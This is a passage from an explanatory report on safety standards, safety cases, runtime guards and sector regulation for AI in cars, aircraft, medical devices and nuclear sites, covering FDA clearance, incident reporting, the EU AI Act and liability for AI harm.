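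Several of these documents are changing. ISO had a working draft of a new version of ISO 21448 in July 2026, and its *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* will be the first part of a planned series numbered 8800. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that a new edition of that standard would come out in 2027 with updates for AI.

| Standard | Current edition | Next step, as of December 2026 |
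|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | National standards bodies are voting on a draft, in a ballot that opened on 14 October |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Committee is working on a revision |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | ISO registered part 1 of the new series on 7 October |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | None listed |
| ISO 14971 | Third, 2019 | Machine-learning guidance came out in June |

A car company can follow all the road vehicle standards and still produce an unsafe car. The standards describe the work a developer should do and the evidence it should produce, but they cannot establish that a particular model will detect a child in a given situation.

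### Aviation's unfinished standard

Aviation has the strictest software standards of any transport industry, but they fit neural networks badly. Engineers normally check that their tests have run every part of a program. In a neural network, almost any input runs every part, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

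A joint committee of SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE has been working on a replacement since 2019. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), give an earlier target of June. An earlier ballot produced about 1,800 comments.

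As drafted, the first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes the two most critical of aviation's five software levels, A and B, where a failure could cause a crash or serious injuries. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans the same limits for its first approvals, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. EASA is also writing its own AI rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency published a first proposal in November 2025 and had not yet responded to the public comments by September 2026.

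In an early project that fits within such limits, Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company agreed with US regulators on what evidence would show that the network met the rules. Pilots can ignore its recommendations, and following a bad one should at worst waste some fuel.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's critique

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, doubt that a learned component can have a strong one of its own. They reason that if engineers know only that a system has run for 10,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 10,000 is about even. In conventional software, engineers can also examine the design for faults. If that makes them 95% confident that there are none, the same 10,000-hour test supports a prediction of about 100,000 hours without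 failure. That may be enough for a small fleet's first year, and each year of safe operation then supports a longer prediction.

Engineers cannot examine a large neural network this way, so they have only test results, which are far too weak as evidence for the strictest targets. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the safety argument has to rest on the surrounding system. They criticise AI companies' safety frameworks for relying on adversarial testing and further training of the model itself, which they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

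The obvious objection to Bloomfield and Rushby is that Waymo's cars rely on learned perception and have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. For common kinds of crash, an operating record can justify a claim that no examination of the neural network could. The strength of this objection depends on how safe the cars need to be. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that Germany, with about 3,200 road deaths a year, would regard even 320 deaths from driverless cars as a disaster. If the public wants cars to be 100 or 1,000 times safer than human drivers, Waymo's record is far too short to show that they are, and the remaining confidence has to come from the design of the whole car.

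### Guards and their blind spots

This usually means adding a guard, also called a runtime monitor. The AI proposes an action, and a simpler program checks it against a safety rule and intervenes if the check fails. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that has to stay inside a permitted area. Ordinary navigation equipment can locate the drone, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. The claim that the drone stays inside the area therefore doesn't depend on how well the AI flies within it.

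A car is harder to guard because the guard needs the locations of pedestrians. Several proposed guards check the car's planned path against the AI's own map of nearby objects. They can catch a dangerous path, but if the AI fails to detect a pedestrian, that pedestrian is missing from the map and the guard approves the path. Such detection failures can greatly reduce safety.

Suppose a car's AI makes one dangerous plan every 10,000 hours and the guard misses one in 10,000 of those plans. If the failures are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in 100 million hours. But suppose 5% of the dangerous plans occur because a person is absent from the map the guard shares with the AI. The guard misses all of these, so a dangerous action gets through about once in 200,000 hours, 500 times as often.

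The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg had this kind of weakness. Its sensors detected her, but the software kept switching its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and something else, so it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that used the same tracking data would not have predicted the collision.

Giving the guard its own sensors and learned model helps, but nobody can prove that the two models will fail at different times. A guard without AI, such as a radar that triggers the brakes, is easier to trust but cruder. It might brake hard for an empty cardboard box, and frequent hard braking is dangerous in traffic.

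Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend layers of protection, as in a nuclear power station, where a control system runs the plant, a second system steps in when conditions drift towards a limit, and a simple shutdown system stops the reactor if both fail. In a car, a cautious second AI could change lanes to avoid the box before the emergency brake reacts. Only the emergency brake would need strong evidence that it works; the second AI would only have to make sudden braking rare. This design is sensible for collisions straight ahead, but it would do little about side impacts or a taxi that stops safely in front of an ambulance.

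The stroke hospital could apply the same idea cheaply with a timer that alerts a senior doctor when any brain scan has waited 75 minutes. A second AI trained on similar scans would probably miss many of the same strokes, but the timer does not depend on what the scan shows. Most of its alarms would be for patients without strokes, but it would limit the harm if radiologists began to neglect unflagged scans. It should run on a separate computer so that one crash cannot stop both the software and the timer.

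### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, completed about 18 months before the fire. Producing it had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

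BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the Nimrod's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as an independent adviser (Haddon-Cave, 2009). In *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry, Haddon-Cave found that the case was full of errors and missed the main dangers. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a "tick-box" exercise, according to passages quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

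People could easily make the same assumption about AI. A hospital whose stroke software has run for three years without a complaint may see little reason to question the software's safety case, even though strokes the software fails to flag don't lead to complaints. An AI system's safety case also needs revising more often than an aircraft's, because the software changes every few months. Staff under pressure to keep up may change the version number and leave the old argument as it was.

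Writing a safety case to persuade readers adds to the danger, because its writers look for evidence that the system is safe. One remedy is to pay someone to argue that it is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby want critics to challenge each claim before anyone relies on it. The Nimrod safety case was flawed even though it had an independent adviser, so critics also need the time and authority to reject a case.

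### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Defenders of safety cases reply that Nimrod shows the harm done by a bad safety case, not a flaw in the method. Haddon-Cave broadly agreed. His review recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, and having the people who operate the equipment write them. The defence is reasonable, but it can become an excuse because defenders can use it after any accident. Even if safety cases work well when experts write them, they are a weak safeguard if organisations often do them badly.

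There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* reports that most practitioners consider them effective, but that few studies have measured their effect. One reason, according to *Ethical Assurance* (2021), is that industries mostly use safety cases where accidents are severe but rare, so a change in the accident rate would take a very long time to detect. Industries also tend to adopt them after a disaster, when they are changing equipment and training as well. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, and their effect is hard to separate from that of the other reforms.

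Commercial aviation achieved its excellent safety record mainly through detailed standards that specify which checks engineers carry out, rather than through safety cases. An industry with decades of experience can write its lessons into such standards. Engineers have less experience with learned components, so the explicit argument in a safety case is more useful there, because critics can at least see which assumptions to attack.

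Researchers could test safety cases without waiting for accidents by planting known flaws in realistic ones, such as the assumption about unflagged scans, and counting how many flaws reviewers find. They could also give other reviewers the same evidence without the argument, to see whether the argument helps reviewers find the flaws or only makes the system look safer.

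## What sector regulators check before and after deployment

A safety case protects people only if somebody outside the project can reject it. In most essential services, that is a regulator's job. Some regulators examine the evidence before a system enters service, while others step in mainly after an accident. Regulators can be compared by what a company must show before use, who checks it, what the company must report afterwards, and who can stop the system.

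| Regime | Shown before use | Who checks | Reported afterwards | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Usually, equivalence to a device already on sale | The FDA | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | The FDA, the maker or the hospital |
| US driverless cars | Compliance with vehicle standards that include no driving test for the software | The company, and in some states a state agency | Crashes and safety defects | NHTSA through a recall, or a state that issues permits |
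| British driverless cars, under a law not yet fully in force | Driving at least as safe as a careful and competent person's | The government | Safety data and incidents | The government |
| Aircraft | Compliance with rules and tests agreed with the regulator | The aviation regulator | Failures, accidents and many near misses | The aviation regulator |
| British nuclear sites | A safety case | The operator, then the nuclear regulator | Incidents | The operator or the nuclear regulator |

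The National Academies committee noted that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally gets involved early in the development of a safety system, while NHTSA, the road safety regulator, more often gets involved near the end.

### Clearance by comparison with an earlier device

About 96% of AI medical devices on the US market entered it through 510(k) clearance. The maker chooses a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and shows that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the new device must be at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

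A device with no suitable predicate can take the De Novo route if its risk is low or moderate. Its maker has to show that it is safe and effective in its own right. Once authorized, the device can serve as a predicate for later ones. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, the strictest route, which usually involves clinical trials.

Stroke software shows how the comparison works. In February 2018 the FDA authorised a Viz.ai program through the De Novo route that alerts specialists when a scan suggests a blocked artery in the brain. Six months later the agency cleared an Aidoc program that looks for bleeding in the brain on a different type of scan, with the Viz.ai program as its predicate. The FDA could treat the two as equivalent because both bring urgent scans to a specialist's attention sooner. Aidoc had to test its program's accuracy on past scans, but it did not have to show that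 patients recovered better.

Judging a new device by comparison with an earlier one, called the predicate, is reasonable for a program that measures the size of an organ slightly faster than the last one did. It works less well when the predicate has little evidence behind it, because a long series of devices can then depend on a first one that nobody tested on patients.

### How many devices researchers could trace to a trial

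In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched the FDA's clearance summaries of all AI devices authorised by 5 December 2025 for links to trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial register. They then looked for publications from those trials. They found linked trials for 34 devices, or 2.5%. Twelve had posted results on the register and 12 had led to a peer-reviewed paper.

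The researchers then checked each trial's main outcome. In 28 trials it was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health, and in three it was a feature of the process, such as workflow. Only three trials had a main outcome that patients would notice directly, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life.

Radiology accounts for much of the shortage of trials. It had 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials, while the other specialties had 31 trials for 298 devices, or about one for every ten. Only nine of the 34 trials had more than 500 participants, and only nine reported results for any subgroup of patients. Of the 34, 32 had industry sponsors.

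The paper's title claims more than its method can support. A search that starts from FDA summaries can miss a trial that academics run after clearance. It missed the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which began years after the first version of its software reached the US market. "Three tested on patient outcomes" therefore counts only those this search could find. The paper also calls all 34 trials prospective, meaning they followed patients forward in time, but its own table lists four as retrospective. The general picture would hold even if the researchers had missed nine trials for every one they found, because three quarters of the devices would still have none.

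It is harder to say how many devices should have such a trial. If software cut deaths among emergency patients from 5% to 4.5%, an impressive result, a trial would need about 57,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting it. A trial of a stroke alert could use time to treatment, a cheaper and fairly good measure because doctors already know that faster treatment saves brain tissue. A survival trial would be a waste of money for a program that reduces noise in images. But when software decides which patients a doctor sees first, or which cancers get a second look, its accuracy on old scans is weak evidence of what staff will do with its output, and the FDA could reasonably ask for more.

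Abulibdeh and colleagues contrast AI with drugs and implants, which they say hospitals cannot adopt without proof of clinical impact. That is broadly right for new drugs, but some implants also came through 510(k), including a metal hip joint that its maker recalled in 2010 after many had failed in patients. The weakness in the 510(k) route therefore predates AI.

According to the medical reference service epocrates, the researchers suggest that hospitals could soon set up AI formularies, modelled on their lists of approved drugs, and check each tool against local standards before and after adding it. They also suggest that the FDA could later require evidence in stages: tests on representative past data before clearance, studies in working clinics around the time of clearance, and trials of patient outcomes across several hospitals afterwards. The staged plan is better for small hospitals,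 which often cannot do their own testing.

### Software that never reaches the FDA

The FDA oversees software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). Congress narrowed that definition in 2016. Software that advises a health professional can fall outside it if it does not analyse images or signals and the professional can independently review the reasons for its advice. Administrative software is generally excluded too. These exclusions cover most AI scribes, the programs insurers use to approve treatments, and the care-management algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were.

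Abulibdeh and colleagues include Epic's first sepsis model among their warnings about poorly validated AI. Hospitals adopted the model without FDA clearance, so it is also an example of this regulatory gap. In 2022 the FDA explained that it considers software a medical device if it warns of a time-critical condition such as sepsis. It authorised its first AI sepsis test, made by Prenosis, in April 2024, six years after Epic released its model.

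A rule that depends on whether a doctor can review the reasons also assumes that doctors do review them, but the experiments on automation bias give little support for that assumption. The National Academies committee made a related point about advisory tools in medical imaging. Regulators accept these tools partly because a doctor remains responsible for the patient, whereas engineers in other safety-critical fields normally have to show that a safety system works without a person correcting it.

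### Reports of harm from hospitals

After a device goes on sale, its manufacturer must report to the FDA any deaths and serious injuries the device may have caused, and any malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions. The FDA publishes many of these reports in a database called MAUDE. The FDA can also order a recall, although companies nearly always start one themselves. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 AI devices, which found that 6% had been involved in recalls and that nearly half of those recalls came within a year of clearance.

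Rules for reporting device malfunctions suit obvious faults, such as an overheating infusion pump, better than they suit AI errors. A radiologist who misses a tumour because the software did not mark it may never learn that the tumour was there, and a colleague who finds it a year later is unlikely to think of it as a device malfunction. Even for ordinary equipment, congressional investigators found in 1986 that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of device problems to the FDA. Congress has since made some reporting compulsory. But if 100 hospitals each had one similar AI error a month and reported only 1% of them, the FDA would receive about one report a month and need ten months to collect ten.

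ECRI, a US nonprofit that investigates problems with medical equipment, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026, according to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026). By November it had begun to receive reports, and its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced that the FDA had given it a contract to help develop a way of measuring how AI devices perform over time in the hospitals that use them. Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of participating hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

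Routine measurement could find missed cases that staff did not notice or report. But ECRI cannot require hospitals to join, so the hospitals that join may be the ones that already monitor their software well.

Schabacker also asked who in a hospital has the authority to stop a device. The hospital has to assign at least three decisions: overriding the device for one patient, suspending it across a department, and declaring it safe to use again. A nurse may be able to override the device immediately, but if only a committee that meets monthly can suspend it, the department's other nurses each have to override the same fault until the committee meets.

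### American roads

US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal performance standards for brakes, lights, airbags and other equipment. NHTSA does not approve cars before sale, but it can later buy and test them, investigate suspected defects and order recalls. None of the standards sets a driving test for the software, so a company can put a driverless car on the road without proving to any federal agency that it drives well. The company needs advance federal permission mainly when the car lacks equipment the standards require. This permission takes the form of an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

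Self-certification has worked tolerably for brakes because the standard describes a test that anyone can repeat. A company that lies about its stopping distance therefore risks being caught. Driving software has no agreed test, so NHTSA has to infer safety problems from crashes.

Since 2021, a standing NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes in which automated driving was in use shortly before impact. In 2025, the agency extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. A company must also notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that its vehicles have a safety defect, a decision it may reach weeks after the first incident.

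Crash reports depend on the company's candour as well. Cruise's first reports of the October 2023 crash in San Francisco left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million the following year. Other agencies were also investigating that crash, and there was a video. A less conspicuous omission could easily go unnoticed. The federal data, like Waymo's own crash figures, also leave out cases where a car blocks an ambulance.

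Some states fill part of the gap by requiring permits. In California, a company needs one from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test or deploy driverless cars, and another from the public utilities regulator to carry paying passengers. Texas had no such requirement until its legislature passed one in 2025. California still bases its permits mostly on what companies declare about their own testing, and the state does not road-test the cars itself.

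A permit is useful mainly because the state can take it away. California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and in November 2026 it barred Waymo from freeways within a week of the cars' latest entry into a closed freeway. A federal recall is usually slower and requires the company to repair its cars, which often keep driving until the repair is ready. But a state can act only within its borders, and cities have even less power. San Francisco's fire department had to work around stalled taxis that the city had no authority to suspend.

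### Permission before use in Britain and Europe

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in 2024, takes the opposite approach. The government must authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself, and a named company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how it drives. The Act requires safety principles meant to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Ministers planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

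That standard is stricter than the average human driver used in most of Waymo's comparisons, and there is no mileage record to measure it against. The government cannot wait for direct proof about deaths, because a company cannot drive enough miles commercially without permission. British officials will therefore have to base an authorisation on their informed opinion of safety cases, simulations, track tests and records from other countries. The US federal government requires less than this.

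The Act deals more systematically with problems that arise after deployment. Companies must share safety information, and withholding it or giving false information can be a crime. Inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame, as accident investigators do in aviation. The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation. It must consult affected emergency services and traffic authorities before it permits a driverless passenger service. A similar requirement in San Francisco would have given the fire department a formal chance to raise concerns before the blackout.

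In the European Union, a national authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and the other member states accept its decision. EU rules from 2022 apply this to fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer must undergo an audit of its safety management, submit its vehicle for tests and report what happens in service. As adopted, the rules covered only production runs of up to 1,500 cars of one type a year. Many countries use a United Nations agreement for vehicle standards, and an older regulation under it covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft for automated driving in general, built around a safety case and an audit of the company.

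One weakness of prior approval is that a manufacturer can choose which national authority to approach, and some have far more experience with automated driving than others. The public may also assume that the state has verified more about an approved car than it could.

### Aircraft and nuclear sites

An aircraft maker agrees with the regulator at the start of a project which rules apply and what evidence will show that the design meets them. This lets the regulator object to an AI component before the company has built an aircraft around it. If a design has a feature the rules did not anticipate, the FAA can write special conditions for it. The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI safety proposes to start with lower-risk uses and to treat models that keep learning in service separately from those that don't. European plans are similar, and neither comes close to covering a model that flies a passenger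 aircraft by itself.

Early involvement does not guarantee a thorough check. The FAA had worked with Boeing on the 737 MAX from the beginning, but it let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking. Boeing also made the software that pushed the plane's nose down more powerful, without making the extent of the change clear to key FAA staff. Two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the plane three days after the second crash, later than most other regulators, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

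Aviation has better incident reporting. Manufacturers must report certain failures within 24 hours, and since 1976 NASA has run a separate system where pilots, controllers and mechanics can report their own mistakes. NASA removes their names, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The system receives about 100,000 reports a year, most about events in which nobody was hurt. A doctor who has followed a wrong AI suggestion has much less reason to record the mistake, because the record could be used in a lawsuit.

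Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to the licence of every nuclear site. The operator must have a safety case, review changes according to how much they could affect safety, and report incidents. ONR can order it to shut down a plant. These rules do not forbid AI, and ONR does not tell operators which technology to use, but they must justify their choice.

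Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR, explains why it is hard for a nuclear operator to list the hazards of a learned model. The model lacks a specification and its reasoning is hidden, which are problems for engineers in every sector. If the model keeps learning in use, the operator would also have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which the report describes as infeasible in most cases. It recommends analysing the whole system around the model before the model itself. This is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's view, which is unsurprising because Bloomfield co-founded Adelard.

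According to the report, AI is more promising in design and maintenance, where people may be able to check its output before anything depends on it. For example, a model might predict when a pump needs servicing. Robots could also clean up old sites, where excessive caution carries its own risk because the alternative is to send people into radiation. AI may also enter nuclear plants without this careful selection. Adelard expects ordinary commercial products to increasingly contain code written by language models, so an operator could buy a new valve controller and bring in AI-written software without having decided to use AI.

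### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act adds general rules for AI to these sector laws. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a product that already needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of one. This covers much medical software. The Act also lists high-risk uses, including safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, the assessment of people's creditworthiness, and the dispatch of ambulances and fire engines.

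The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and monitor the system in use. National authorities can order a dangerous system off the market. For most of the listed uses, however, providers assess their own compliance, as carmakers do in the United States. This would apply to a company that sells ambulance dispatch software.

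Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 because technical standards were running late, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to move the start dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, which gives suppliers some reason to sell early and avoid major design changes.

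How the EU AI Act works alongside sector law depends on the product. For a medical device, the private body that already assesses the device also checks the AI requirements, so the maker should need only one assessment. Cars and aircraft are mostly exempt from the Act's direct duties, and the EU has to write equivalent requirements into the rules for those sectors instead. In December 2025 the Commission proposed treating medical devices the same way. Device makers would welcome a single rulebook, but the AI requirements could lapse in the move because the medical rules that would replace them are not yet available.

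The National Academies committee concluded that regulators need to align general AI rules and sector standards. An electricity company, for example, may have to comply with the AI Act, cybersecurity law and its energy regulator's rules for one piece of software, and complete a different form for each.

### Why incident counts mislead

The AI Act will also require providers to report serious incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes AI reporting duties as narrow and fragmented. Reports under the Act will go to different parts of the EU system, and no rule requires anyone to combine or publish them. The definition of a serious incident also leaves out many harms. For example, it covers disruption to critical infrastructure only if the disruption is "serious and irreversible", which might exclude a power cut or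 a citywide traffic jam that ends the same night.

Better reporting would still need careful reading. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses of the system × harm per use × share of harm that people report

Suppose reports of harm from a diagnostic tool rise from 50 one year to 120 the next. If hospitals used the tool twice as often in the second year, and staff training raised the share of harms reported from 5% to 10%, harm per use fell by 40%. A regulator that looked only at the number of reports would punish an improvement and might discourage hospitals from reporting harm.

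Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. In a public database built from news stories, they found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Their estimate of the number of cases behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because three of the 2025 entries described large groups of people. The researchers recommend estimating harm and use separately, and giving no answer when the evidence is too thin.

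Roads are one of the few areas where regulators can measure safety directly, because crashes produce police reports and companies know their mileage. NHTSA could make its crash data far more useful by requiring companies to report that mileage. Measuring safety is harder in medicine, because the FDA does not know how many times hospitals run each program and rarely learns about the harm from missed diagnoses.

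### Proof before broad use, and the cost of waiting

The National Academies committee wants regulators to make manufacturers demonstrate that a system is safe enough before it goes into broad use, rather than rely on investigations after accidents. It also suggests wider use of boards like those that review medical research on people. Such review has a moral basis on public roads, where driverless cars are tested around cyclists who, unlike the passengers, have not chosen to take part.

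Delaying deployment can also kill people. Waymo's cars had about 55 fewer serious crashes over 271 million miles than expected from the benchmark for human drivers. If regulators had insisted on statistical proof about deaths before allowing any commercial service, humans would have driven most of those miles. Officials may be too cautious because the people harmed by delay are hard to identify, whereas someone injured by a robotaxi is easy to identify and will probably take legal action.

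A made-up example helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose a new hospital tool has an 80% chance of saving 50 lives a year and a 20% chance of costing 100. A one-year trial would reveal which. On average, the lives saved would be:

| Approach | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Release the tool and never check | 20 | 20 |
| Run the trial, then release the tool only if it works | 0 | 40 |
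| Release the tool, and withdraw it after a year if monitoring shows harm | 20 | 40 |

Releasing the tool immediately is the best choice if monitoring would expose a harmful tool within a year. If nobody would notice the harm, waiting for the trial catches up by the end of the second year and is better from then on. The case for early release therefore depends on good reporting afterward, which in US hospitals is weaker than the checks before release. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring that adds burdens regardless of risk, Bettelheim reports. The request about monitoring is fair for a low-risk tool, but a company that wants quick market access for a riskier one has a poor argument for light monitoring as well.

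The example assumes that a hospital can withdraw the tool after a year, which gets harder once the hospital has reorganised its staff around it. Waiting is also only worthwhile if it produces evidence. If an application sits in a queue for a year, patients whom the tool could have saved will die, and nobody will learn anything more about the tool.

The committee asks for proof before broad use, not before any use, which leaves room for a compromise. A regulator could let a company operate in a few hospitals or one part of a city, require it to report harm and the amount of use, and allow it to expand as the evidence improves. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out systems under a regulator's supervision, can help at the earliest stage. ONR took part in one in 2023 that produced trial safety cases for nuclear uses of AI. Limited release would reveal too little about very rare and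 very large accidents, such as the loss of a reactor or an airliner, so regulators in those sectors are right to demand stronger arguments in advance.

### Too few people to do the checking

All these regimes need staff who understand both machine learning and the service they regulate. According to *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA authorised 331 AI devices in 2025, compared with an average of two a year between 1995 and 2015. Early in 2025, the US government dismissed a number of the agency's device reviewers, including AI specialists, then asked some of them to come back. NHTSA's small office for automated vehicles lost staff in the same round of cuts.

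A regulator can hire outside experts, as ONR did with Adelard and the FDA has done with ECRI. This works for writing guidance or designing a monitoring scheme, but is less suitable for deciding whether to clear a particular product, because many of the qualified people work for or advise the companies that make such products. Shortages of expertise also push regulators towards the easiest checks. It is quicker to compare a device with its predicate, or to confirm that a safety case has all its chapters, than to assess whether radiologists will ignore the scans the software leaves unflagged.

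### Who pays when a patient is harmed

Courts can put pressure on companies where regulators do not, but only if claims are brought against somebody who could have prevented the harm. In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, proposed separate responsibilities for doctors, AI developers and healthcare organisations. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarises the AMA's reasoning that doctors should not have to protect patients from harm by AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

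Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the proposal also targets indemnification clauses, contract terms under which one party agrees to cover another's legal costs. Suppose a fault in a program used by 100 hospitals injures 20 patients a year, at $200,000 a claim, and the developer could fix it for $1 million. The fix would prevent $4 million in claims a year. But if the contracts make hospitals pay the claims, the developer saves nothing by fixing the fault, while the hospitals lose an average of $40,000 a year each and have no access to the code.

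Contracts can also protect a developer by leaving final medical decisions to doctors. Bettelheim describes an Alabama case over a death that followed the use of a heart screening tool. The developer was not held liable because its licence agreement included such a term. Human oversight therefore served as a legal defence, regardless of what the doctor could have noticed.

In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry enough insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Hospitals, insurers and others that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for the harm its errors cause. An earlier AMA policy, quoted by Nashville Medical News, already assigned liability to anyone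 who requires the use of AI, and to developers of autonomous systems for their systems' failures.

The AMA's argument is strongest for errors a doctor cannot see, such as a triage program putting a patient too far down the queue before any doctor has looked at the case, and weaker where checking the output is the doctor's job. If "as intended" means that a radiologist reads every scan, a radiologist who only glanced at one should not be exempt from liability. A broad exemption would also remove one of the few incentives to check carefully, and the AMA represents the doctors who would benefit from it. Laws could instead make a doctor's share of the liability depend on whether the doctor had the time, information and authority to catch the error. Hospitals would then have to record those things, which would be useful in itself.

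European law is shifting liability towards developers. A new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, makes manufacturers responsible for defects in updates they control, and lets a court presume that a product was defective when technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult for the injured person to prove. The National Academies committee still listed a separate directive on AI liability as a proposal, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

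Britain has a simpler arrangement for cars. Under a 2018 law, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. The victim does not have to find out whether a sensor, a map or an update caused the crash, and the insurer has the money and the motive to do so. A similar scheme for medical AI would be harder to run because a sick patient may get worse even with proper care, so someone would still have to decide whether the software made a difference.
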